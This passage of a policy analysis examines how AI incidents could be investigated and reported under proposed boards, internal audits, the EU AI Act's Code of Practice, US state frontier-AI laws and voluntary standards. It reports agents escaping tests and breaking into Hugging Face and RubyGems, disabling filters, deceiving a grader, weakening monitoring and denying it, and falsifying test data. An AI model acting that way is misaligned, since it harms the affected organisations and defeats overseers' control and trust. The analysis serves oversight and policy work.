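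A board like this for AI would change the answers to nearly all of the seven questions. It would choose its own cases, use public money, set the scope and decide what to publish. It wouldn't need an invitation to return. In the Hugging Face case, it could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the research model and to let investigators run it on a secure system. It could also have asked the on-call staff why they advised against stopping the test.

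An AI board would be expensive. It would need people who understand how companies train large models, and it would compete for them with employers that pay far more. It would need a great deal of computing power. At METR's rate, the analysis alone would cost about $4 million a year for ten incidents of this size, and METR spent only six days on site. The board would also hold several companies' secrets in one place, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at any single developer.

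Speed is another difficulty. A final report on an air accident often takes a year or more, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI board would have to publish early findings within weeks and correct them later, as aviation investigators do with preliminary reports. Lawmakers would also have to decide which incidents justify a full investigation and what happens when a model, its operator and its victim are in different countries.

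Jackson and Ford warn that government control of AI has pitfalls, and that nobody agrees on how outside monitoring should work or how to enforce it. A board that only investigates avoids some of these problems because it does not decide who may train a model or when a company may release one. But it would depend on regulators or public pressure to get its recommendations carried out.

### Internal audit and protection for researchers

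Internal auditors are a cheaper option. They are company employees, but they report to the board of directors or a board committee instead of the managers whose work they examine. This arrangement is much like that of the US Navy's submarine red team. Auditors can see nearly everything, including material too sensitive to show outsiders, and they stay at the company after outside investigators leave.

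Auditors are well suited to checking corrective actions. To check OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, an auditor could pick 20 such alerts each quarter, measure how long staff took to respond, and interview whoever let an activity continue. No outside evaluator seems likely to do this routine work for years.

Developers pay their own internal auditors and rarely publish the auditors' reports. A board that wants a fast launch may also ignore what the auditors find. A developer could make internal audits more useful to outsiders by publishing the number of overdue corrective actions, without revealing how its systems work.

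Researchers who test a model uninvited need protection from its developer. Someone who looks for ways around a model's safeguards may break the product's terms of use, and the developer can close the account or threaten to sue. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It was also written with security flaws in mind, so someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be sure it applies.

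A law or a binding promise from developers could fill the gap with a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a researcher is protected from lawsuits and account closure. The conditions would have to separate research from abuse. For example, they should cover a researcher who hides instructions in an email to her own account to see whether an assistant leaks her own files, but not one who sends the same email to strangers. Researchers would also have to report the weakness privately and give the developer a fixed time to respond before publishing.

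Under a safe harbour, developers would have to pay people to read reports, many of which would be poor or duplicates, and some attackers would claim to be researchers after getting caught. These drawbacks seem modest, since software companies already run programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The larger limitation is that a safe harbour wouldn't give outsiders access to a developer's internal evidence. It would help people find weaknesses in released products, but it wouldn't have helped anyone investigate the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the evidence was on OpenAI's own servers.

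## What European Union law requires

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would never show an uninvited researcher. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, this power over the most advanced AI models. Article 55 requires developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. It also requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

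The Act doesn't explain what such a test or report should contain. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission over nine months. The final version appeared in July 2025. The relevant part is its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which has ten commitments divided into numbered measures.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning versatile models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The article covers any company that offers such a model on the EU market, including companies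 based outside Europe.

The drafters assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

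Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X (presumably its sister company xAI, which develops the models) signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show the Commission that they comply by other means. The exact deadlines for reporting incidents are in the Code, so Meta has to report a serious incident "without undue delay" but has not committed to a specific number of days.

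### From the safety framework to the Model Report

| Step | Measures | What a signatory must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1.1–1.4 | Define measurable risk tiers, the safeguards for each, who is responsible, and when it expects to reach the next tier | Approve it at least two weeks before release and show it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Evaluations | 3.2, Appendix 3 | Test what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards resist attack | Fully before release, with lighter tests throughout development |
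| Decision | 4.1, 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin | Before further development, release or use |
| Model Report | 7.1–7.7 | Give the AI Office the results and the reasons for proceeding | By release, with later updates |
| Records | 9.4, 10.1 | Keep incident records, and documentation of the model, its tests and its safeguards | Five years for incidents, ten years after release for the rest |

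Measure 3.2 lists red teaming as only one of several possible methods, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing, so a signatory can't skip it. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skill of the attackers in their threat model and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, and outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. That is far less than 20 business days, but it doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because the 20 days are an example and OpenAI also used other evaluators.

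The Model Report covers much of the same information as the STREAM standard, including how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how it scored the answers, and how the results compare with those of human experts. Under Measure 7.2, the developer also explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, and how it decided to proceed.

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they have a less than 1% chance of including a failure as rare as Astra's falsified data in Apollo's test. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample. The company must separately hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the AI Office depends on the company to recognise those runs.

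The Model Report does not have to state who will fix each weakness, by when, or how the fix performed in a retest. Measure 4.2 does require a new risk assessment when the company finds the overall risk unacceptable, but smaller weaknesses could still go unfixed without anyone outside the company noticing.

A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives an interim report first. The interim report contains the company's reasons for proceeding but not the full test results, so customers may have the model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence. The public may never see most of it, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

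Companies must update the report every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and whenever something materially undermines their reasons for proceeding. New tools, more computing power, serious incidents and near misses can all do this. If the company changes the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version.

### When a company needs outside evaluators

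Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal testing, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, a claim it must support with benchmark scores and an analysis of possible harms. It also doesn't need them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

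The developer chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice in the Model Report. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that gets most of its income from one AI company would probably not qualify, but it is unclear whether an ordinary fee for one job counts as dependence. Evaluators should also control the publication of their findings, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer could weaken this right through its contract with them.

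Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or publications, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limited safe harbour seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so a student who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account can't rely on it.

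These rules apply to tests. No comparable rule requires an outside investigator after an incident, so OpenAI could have met the Code's requirements without inviting METR to study the attack on Hugging Face.

### The incident report, field by field

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. The right-hand column shows what each might have contained after the Hugging Face attack.

| Field | Required information | Hugging Face example |
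|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | When the incident started and ended, or the best estimate | July 11 to July 13, or earlier if the agents' first escape counts as the start |
| 2. Harm | The damage and who suffered it | Commands run on 41 servers, private data read and four code repositories copied |
| 3. Chain of events | What led to the incident, directly or indirectly | The route through the package store, the stolen credentials and the restart of testing on July 7 |
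| 4. Model | Which model took part | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| 5. Evidence | A description of the material that shows the model's role | Transcripts, network logs and the agents' message board |
| 6. Response | What the company has done or will do | Shutting down the tests and the four-part plan |
| 7. Advice to authorities | What the company thinks regulators should do, if anything | Perhaps warning other organisations that use similar package stores |
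| 8. Root cause analysis | The model's outputs that led to the incident and why it produced them, including inputs and failed safeguards | The agents' interest in the grader, the disabled filters and the network controls they got around |
| 9. Patterns | Related patterns from monitoring after release, including data on near misses | Similar behaviour by released models |

The final Code specifies what a root cause analysis must cover but, like the earlier draft, doesn't require a particular method, so a company could use the five whys and stop at a convenient cause. The eighth field also focuses on the model's outputs. Managers' decisions would fit only in the third field, if at all, and a company could fill in all nine fields without explaining why its staff let a test continue.

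The ninth field also has a gap, because the Code defines post-market monitoring as monitoring that starts when a model goes on the market. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June came from internal tests, so the company could argue that they don't belong in this field.

If a company doesn't yet know something, it must record in its report that the information is missing. This helps readers distinguish information the company lacks from information it left out. But these reports go to the authorities, and the Code doesn't require companies to publish them, so engineers at other developers may never learn from them.

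### Deadlines

The first report covers the first seven fields. Under Measure 9.3, its deadline depends on the harm the model caused or is reasonably likely to have caused.

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
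| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine fields, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and deal with the related risks, without anyone having to show that the measures worked.

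This timetable largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that early deadlines produce unreliable explanations, because the root cause analysis can wait. But it sets no overall time limit, so a company that never declares an incident resolved could go on sending updates for years.

### If an agent breaks into another company before release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is testing an unreleased model. On March 1 the developer learns that an agent left the test environment and copied employees' records from a payroll company in Lyon.

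Lawmakers and the Commission disagree about how far the Act applies before a model goes on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development during that period. In September, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, complained that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

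The lawyers mentioned in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) take the opposite view, that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so an accidental escape probably does not count. The Code covers the whole life of a model, including development before release. But because the Code is a way of complying with the Act, it can't easily create a legal duty that the Act leaves out. The case for reporting would be stronger if a released model had been involved alongside the unreleased one.

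If the Act applies, the break-in must still qualify as a "serious incident". The Code uses the definition in Article 3 of the Act, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, although the Code sets a five-day deadline for them. Where the two conflict, the Act's definition prevails.

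The Lyon case would probably qualify because the agent took personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. If it had taken only source code, the developer could argue that copying code does no serious harm to property. If the agent had failed at the payroll company's login page, the event would be a near miss. The developer would not have to file a separate report, but might have to review its safety framework or update the Model Report of a similar model.

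The developer would have to report, even if a contractor like Irregular had run the test. A careful developer would follow the five-day deadline rather than the 15 days for fundamental rights:

- March 1: the developer learns that its model was involved
- March 6: first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, the national authority
- April 3: updated report, if the incident is still unresolved
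- June 19: last day for the final report, if the developer resolves the incident on April 20

It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If an on-call engineer sees the break-in on February 20 but senior managers hear of it on March 1, the report might already be late. The same problem arises if a contractor waits a week before telling the developer. Under a rule that counts from awareness, a company with poor monitoring gets more time after an incident to report it than one that notices at once.

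*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Another OpenAI case shows how uncertain the rule is in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

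OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki for software developers. Four researchers found that 3,103 agents had made 14,666 edits there between May 11 and July 2, mostly to store results and leave messages for one another. In ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), Regnier confirms that the Commission received the report but declines to give the date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the duty is to report without undue delay.

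RubyGems seems to have suffered at least as much disruption as the wiki, yet only the wiki incident led to a report. OpenAI may have had a good legal reason for the difference, but no such reason is public. The Commission could settle the question for other companies by explaining which of the two cases required a report and why.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

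The AI Office can also interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It could therefore ask OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the hacking test continue in June, if the Act covers testing.

Officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before their summer incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations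 and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin, retelling the report in The Next Web, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. The Next Web had not verified this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies but said the requests covered whether models run in environments they can't escape.

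A request for information comes before formal proceedings. As of early December, the Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone or recalled a model under these rules. It could not have fined anyone when the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened, because its powers began only in August.

### Objections and replies

When Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. The complaint was partly justified on incidents, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover. But signing was voluntary, and a company that wants certainty might well prefer a five-day deadline to a later dispute over what "undue delay" means.

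OpenAI, which signed the Code, asks in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* for flexible rules proportionate to the risk. The Code already partly meets this request, since smaller companies can give less detail in their Model Reports and the detail required in an incident report depends on the incident's severity.

Companies also have reason to fear that a frank report will be used against them. The Code recognises that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what the AI Office receives, but neither guarantees that a US court will ignore the report's contents. The AI Office, unlike an air-accident investigator, can also fine the company that reports.

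Safety advocates worry more that the Commission will do too little. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, calls the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape the years that follow. The Commission says its requests have already made companies hand over information, but it won't give details, so outsiders can't judge whether the answers have changed anything.

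Benifei wants more staff and technical expertise for the AI Office, which employs about 125 people. The Code's drafters supported a target of 200 staff to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. According to The New Indian Express, US export controls also delayed the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

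Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that withdrawing a model would prevent the next incident, since a company can say that it has shut that model down and now uses another. This is a serious weakness in a law built around products. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, and OpenAI says it deactivated the model soon afterwards. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a developer's models off from the internet until it has solved the safety problem. That would address the test conditions for any later model, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers models still in testing.

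## What United States law and voluntary standards require

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws that apply to models still in testing. Whether the EU's AI Act applies to such models is disputed. Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model. None of the three laws requires companies to do red teaming or to find out why an incident happened. They mainly require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and require developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

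The three statutes share most of their wording, as shown by a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws together a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers of advanced models operate across the country.

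| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Academic research at the state's universities is exempt. | The same as California |
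| What large developers publish about testing | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report |
| What they publish about outside evaluators | Their approach to using them, and how far evaluators were involved with each new model | The same | The same |
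| Reportable incident | Four kinds, listed below | The same four | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
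| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, but it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties.

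Those penalties are low. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90% to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

### A policy instead of a red-teaming duty

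The safety framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside evaluators, incident response, and the risks of using a model inside the company, but red teaming is not one of them. A large developer has to assess its models, because it must summarise the results, but it can choose the method. It could rely entirely on benchmarks, which the EU's requirement for adversarial testing would not allow.

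A large developer that promises red teaming in its framework must carry it out, because all three laws penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. If a company promises that outside experts will attack its biological safeguards for four weeks before every release, it breaks the law by stopping after one week. A competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" could stop after an afternoon and argue that it had kept its word. Precise promises are more useful to the public but riskier for the company, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making them.

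New York requires detail, which should make such vagueness harder to defend. But in all three states a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. The first company could apparently cut the testing to one week, release its model, and give its reasons afterwards.

The summaries can also be very short. The statutes don't require developers to publish the number of attempts, the testers' hours, which safeguards were on, or the results of a retest. A system card can serve as the required report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

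A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced "extensive red teaming found no way past our safeguards" after one afternoon of testing would risk breaking this rule. State officials could use the rule against the worst security theater, but they would first have to learn how little testing the company had done.

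Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles from a framework for governing AI over its life cycle and finds only partial or vague alignment. It describes the law as "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. The score depends on the choice of principles, and California's legislators had the narrower aim of increasing transparency. But the doubt about disclosure is reasonable when the developer decides how much testing there is to disclose.

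### Which incidents a company has to report

A "critical safety incident" in all three states is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

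A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Few of the known incidents of 2026 seem to meet this definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nothing published about it suggests damage near $1 billion. The definition also covers deception, and OpenAI's agents did try to deceive a grader. The exception for tests meant to bring out deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

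The two OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring systems in October are a closer fit, since one of them wrongly denied it. But if that denial was an honest mistake, the agent used no "deceptive techniques". Whether a company has to report such an incident may therefore depend on its cause, which the law does not require the company to investigate. New York and Illinois reduce this problem because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start their reporting deadlines. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company could claim it had discovered odd behaviour but no deception.

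The report gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, and describes it in "a short and plain statement". The states' forms will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. The report doesn't have to give a cause, a failed safeguard or a corrective action, all of which the EU's Code of Practice requires by the final report. None of the three laws requires reports of near misses.

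The public won't see the reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. State officials will instead publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few companies and such a narrow definition, these summaries may contain little that engineers elsewhere could use.

No state requires a root cause analysis or a public postmortem. New York comes closest, because its new office may consider asking for more information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to require a causal analysis without a new statute. A developer could also promise postmortems in the incident response section of its own framework, and would then have to write them.

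California and Illinois law, unlike the RAISE Act, gives some protection to employees who know what a company has left out. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. An engineer who disagreed with a decision to let a dangerous test continue could use the channel only if the danger was grave enough or the company had broken the law.

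### What Illinois auditors will check

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois legislators then passed an audit requirement by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed the bill in early July 2026, which made Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

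From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor has to be competent, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. It gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking.

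The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency. It explains any important deviations, recommends improvements, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. It also describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

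For the company that promised four weeks of attacks on its biological safeguards, the auditor could ask for the testers' contract, the dated logs, and the name of whoever approved the release. The auditor would report a deviation if the logs covered only one week, but not if the company had promised only one week, even if that was obviously too short. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) accurately describes the duty as a compliance audit. The other two states have no equivalent duty, but the audit doesn't test whether a model is safe.

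The audit also doesn't have to cover the law's section on reporting incidents, so the auditor need not check whether the company should have sent the state a report. The auditor might still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical ones.

State officials will have to rely on the auditor, because the developer sends them a redacted report and the law lets it keep the permitted redactions even when they ask to see more. The auditor may be the only outsider who sees the evidence behind a favourable conclusion.

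The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover financial accounts much more thoroughly than AI safety. An accounting firm can audit a company's records against its policy, but it would need specialists to judge whether a log of attacks shows four weeks of serious work. Illinois accepts firms that hire or contract such specialists. There may not be many available, given that METR's team inside Anthropic has only six members.

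### California's voluntary auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws meant to improve the supply of competent auditors. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence. It must also set procedures for suspending an organisation over failings such as poor records, cybersecurity lapses or false statements in an audit report.

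The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any requirement that developers hire an auditor, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for AI systems, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law sets criteria for the auditors but leaves out both sets of standards.

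In a "covered AI audit" under SB 813, the auditor examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For a large frontier developer, these would include controls for ensuring that staff follow the framework required by SB 53. A verification organisation must also be able to assess the risks of the AI system itself and explain its measurements. That could involve red teaming or reviewing someone else's red-teaming record, but the law prescribes neither. The organisation reports to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to include its findings about each developer.

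A company might still pay for an audit to strengthen its position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's criteria relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is sensible because a court should consider the audit, but the audit shouldn't excuse a company that ignored a warning a month after it.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), collected in March 2026, summarises a version that required auditors to enrol with the state, avoid conflicts of interest and keep clients' information confidential. The state would handle reports of misconduct. Legislators may have changed those details before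 passing the bill. A registry would help developers and customers find auditors and check for past misconduct, but registration alone doesn't prove that an auditor can judge a frontier model.

### The federal position

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on AI developers. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one or a court could strike one down. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law takes precedence. Congress doesn't seem to have passed a law overriding state AI laws by early October 2026.

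The federal government has instead sought voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP, but nobody can enforce it in court. It puts more weight on checking how a company runs itself than the 2023 commitments did, which began with red teaming. An outside auditor could be valuable, but a company faces no legal penalty under the accord for refusing to answer the auditor's questions, whereas it might in Illinois.

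The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has stronger powers. It can compel companies to produce documents and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, even without a law specific to AI. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though an investigation doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If a company advertised a model as thoroughly tested while its own red-teaming record showed serious unfixed weaknesses, that record could become evidence of deception. The FTC cannot use its power over unfair or deceptive practices to make every developer write a postmortem, because it must first find such a practice.

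### What the voluntary standards ask for

The voluntary standards give more specific guidance than the state laws do on testing and learning from incidents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides a company's work into four parts: assigning responsibility ("govern"), working out where its system could cause harm ("map"), testing for those harms ("measure") and dealing with them ("manage"). NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, with suggested actions for risks such as dangerous information and security weaknesses.

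The profile comes close to recommending both records. It suggests red teaming and distinguishes testing by experts, by members of the public, and by people working with AI. It also advises analyzing the results further before managers base decisions on them. After an incident, it suggests reviewing whether the response worked, and it recommends tracking errors and near misses. Companies can pick the actions that suit them, and NIST doesn't check whether they follow through.

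A company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies with ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not any particular model. The standard requires testing, but not necessarily red teaming. Its strongest provision for incidents concerns a "nonconformity", which is a failure to meet one of the standard's requirements or the company's own. The company has to determine the cause, look for similar failures, correct the problem, check whether the correction worked, and keep evidence of all this. These steps make up most of a postmortem, but the company doesn't have to publish the analysis, and an incident in which everyone followed the rules might not count as a nonconformity.

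*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers only reporting. It sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for describing an incident, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. If countries used the same criteria, researchers could count similar incidents across borders, which is hard when each regulator has its own form. A postmortem could start from the completed form but would still have to explain why the incident happened.

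| Document | Testing | After an incident | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Red teaming among the suggested actions | Review the response and track near misses | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Testing required, method left open | Find and correct the causes of any nonconformity | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate |
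| OECD reporting framework | Outside its scope | Describe the incident and its harm in a common format | Nobody, unless a regulator adopts it |

### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

State law can make a voluntary standard binding through a developer's own framework. All three states require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer writes that it follows NIST's advice on red teaming, it must follow that advice or risk a penalty. It could instead write that it "considers" the advice, which would commit it to very little.

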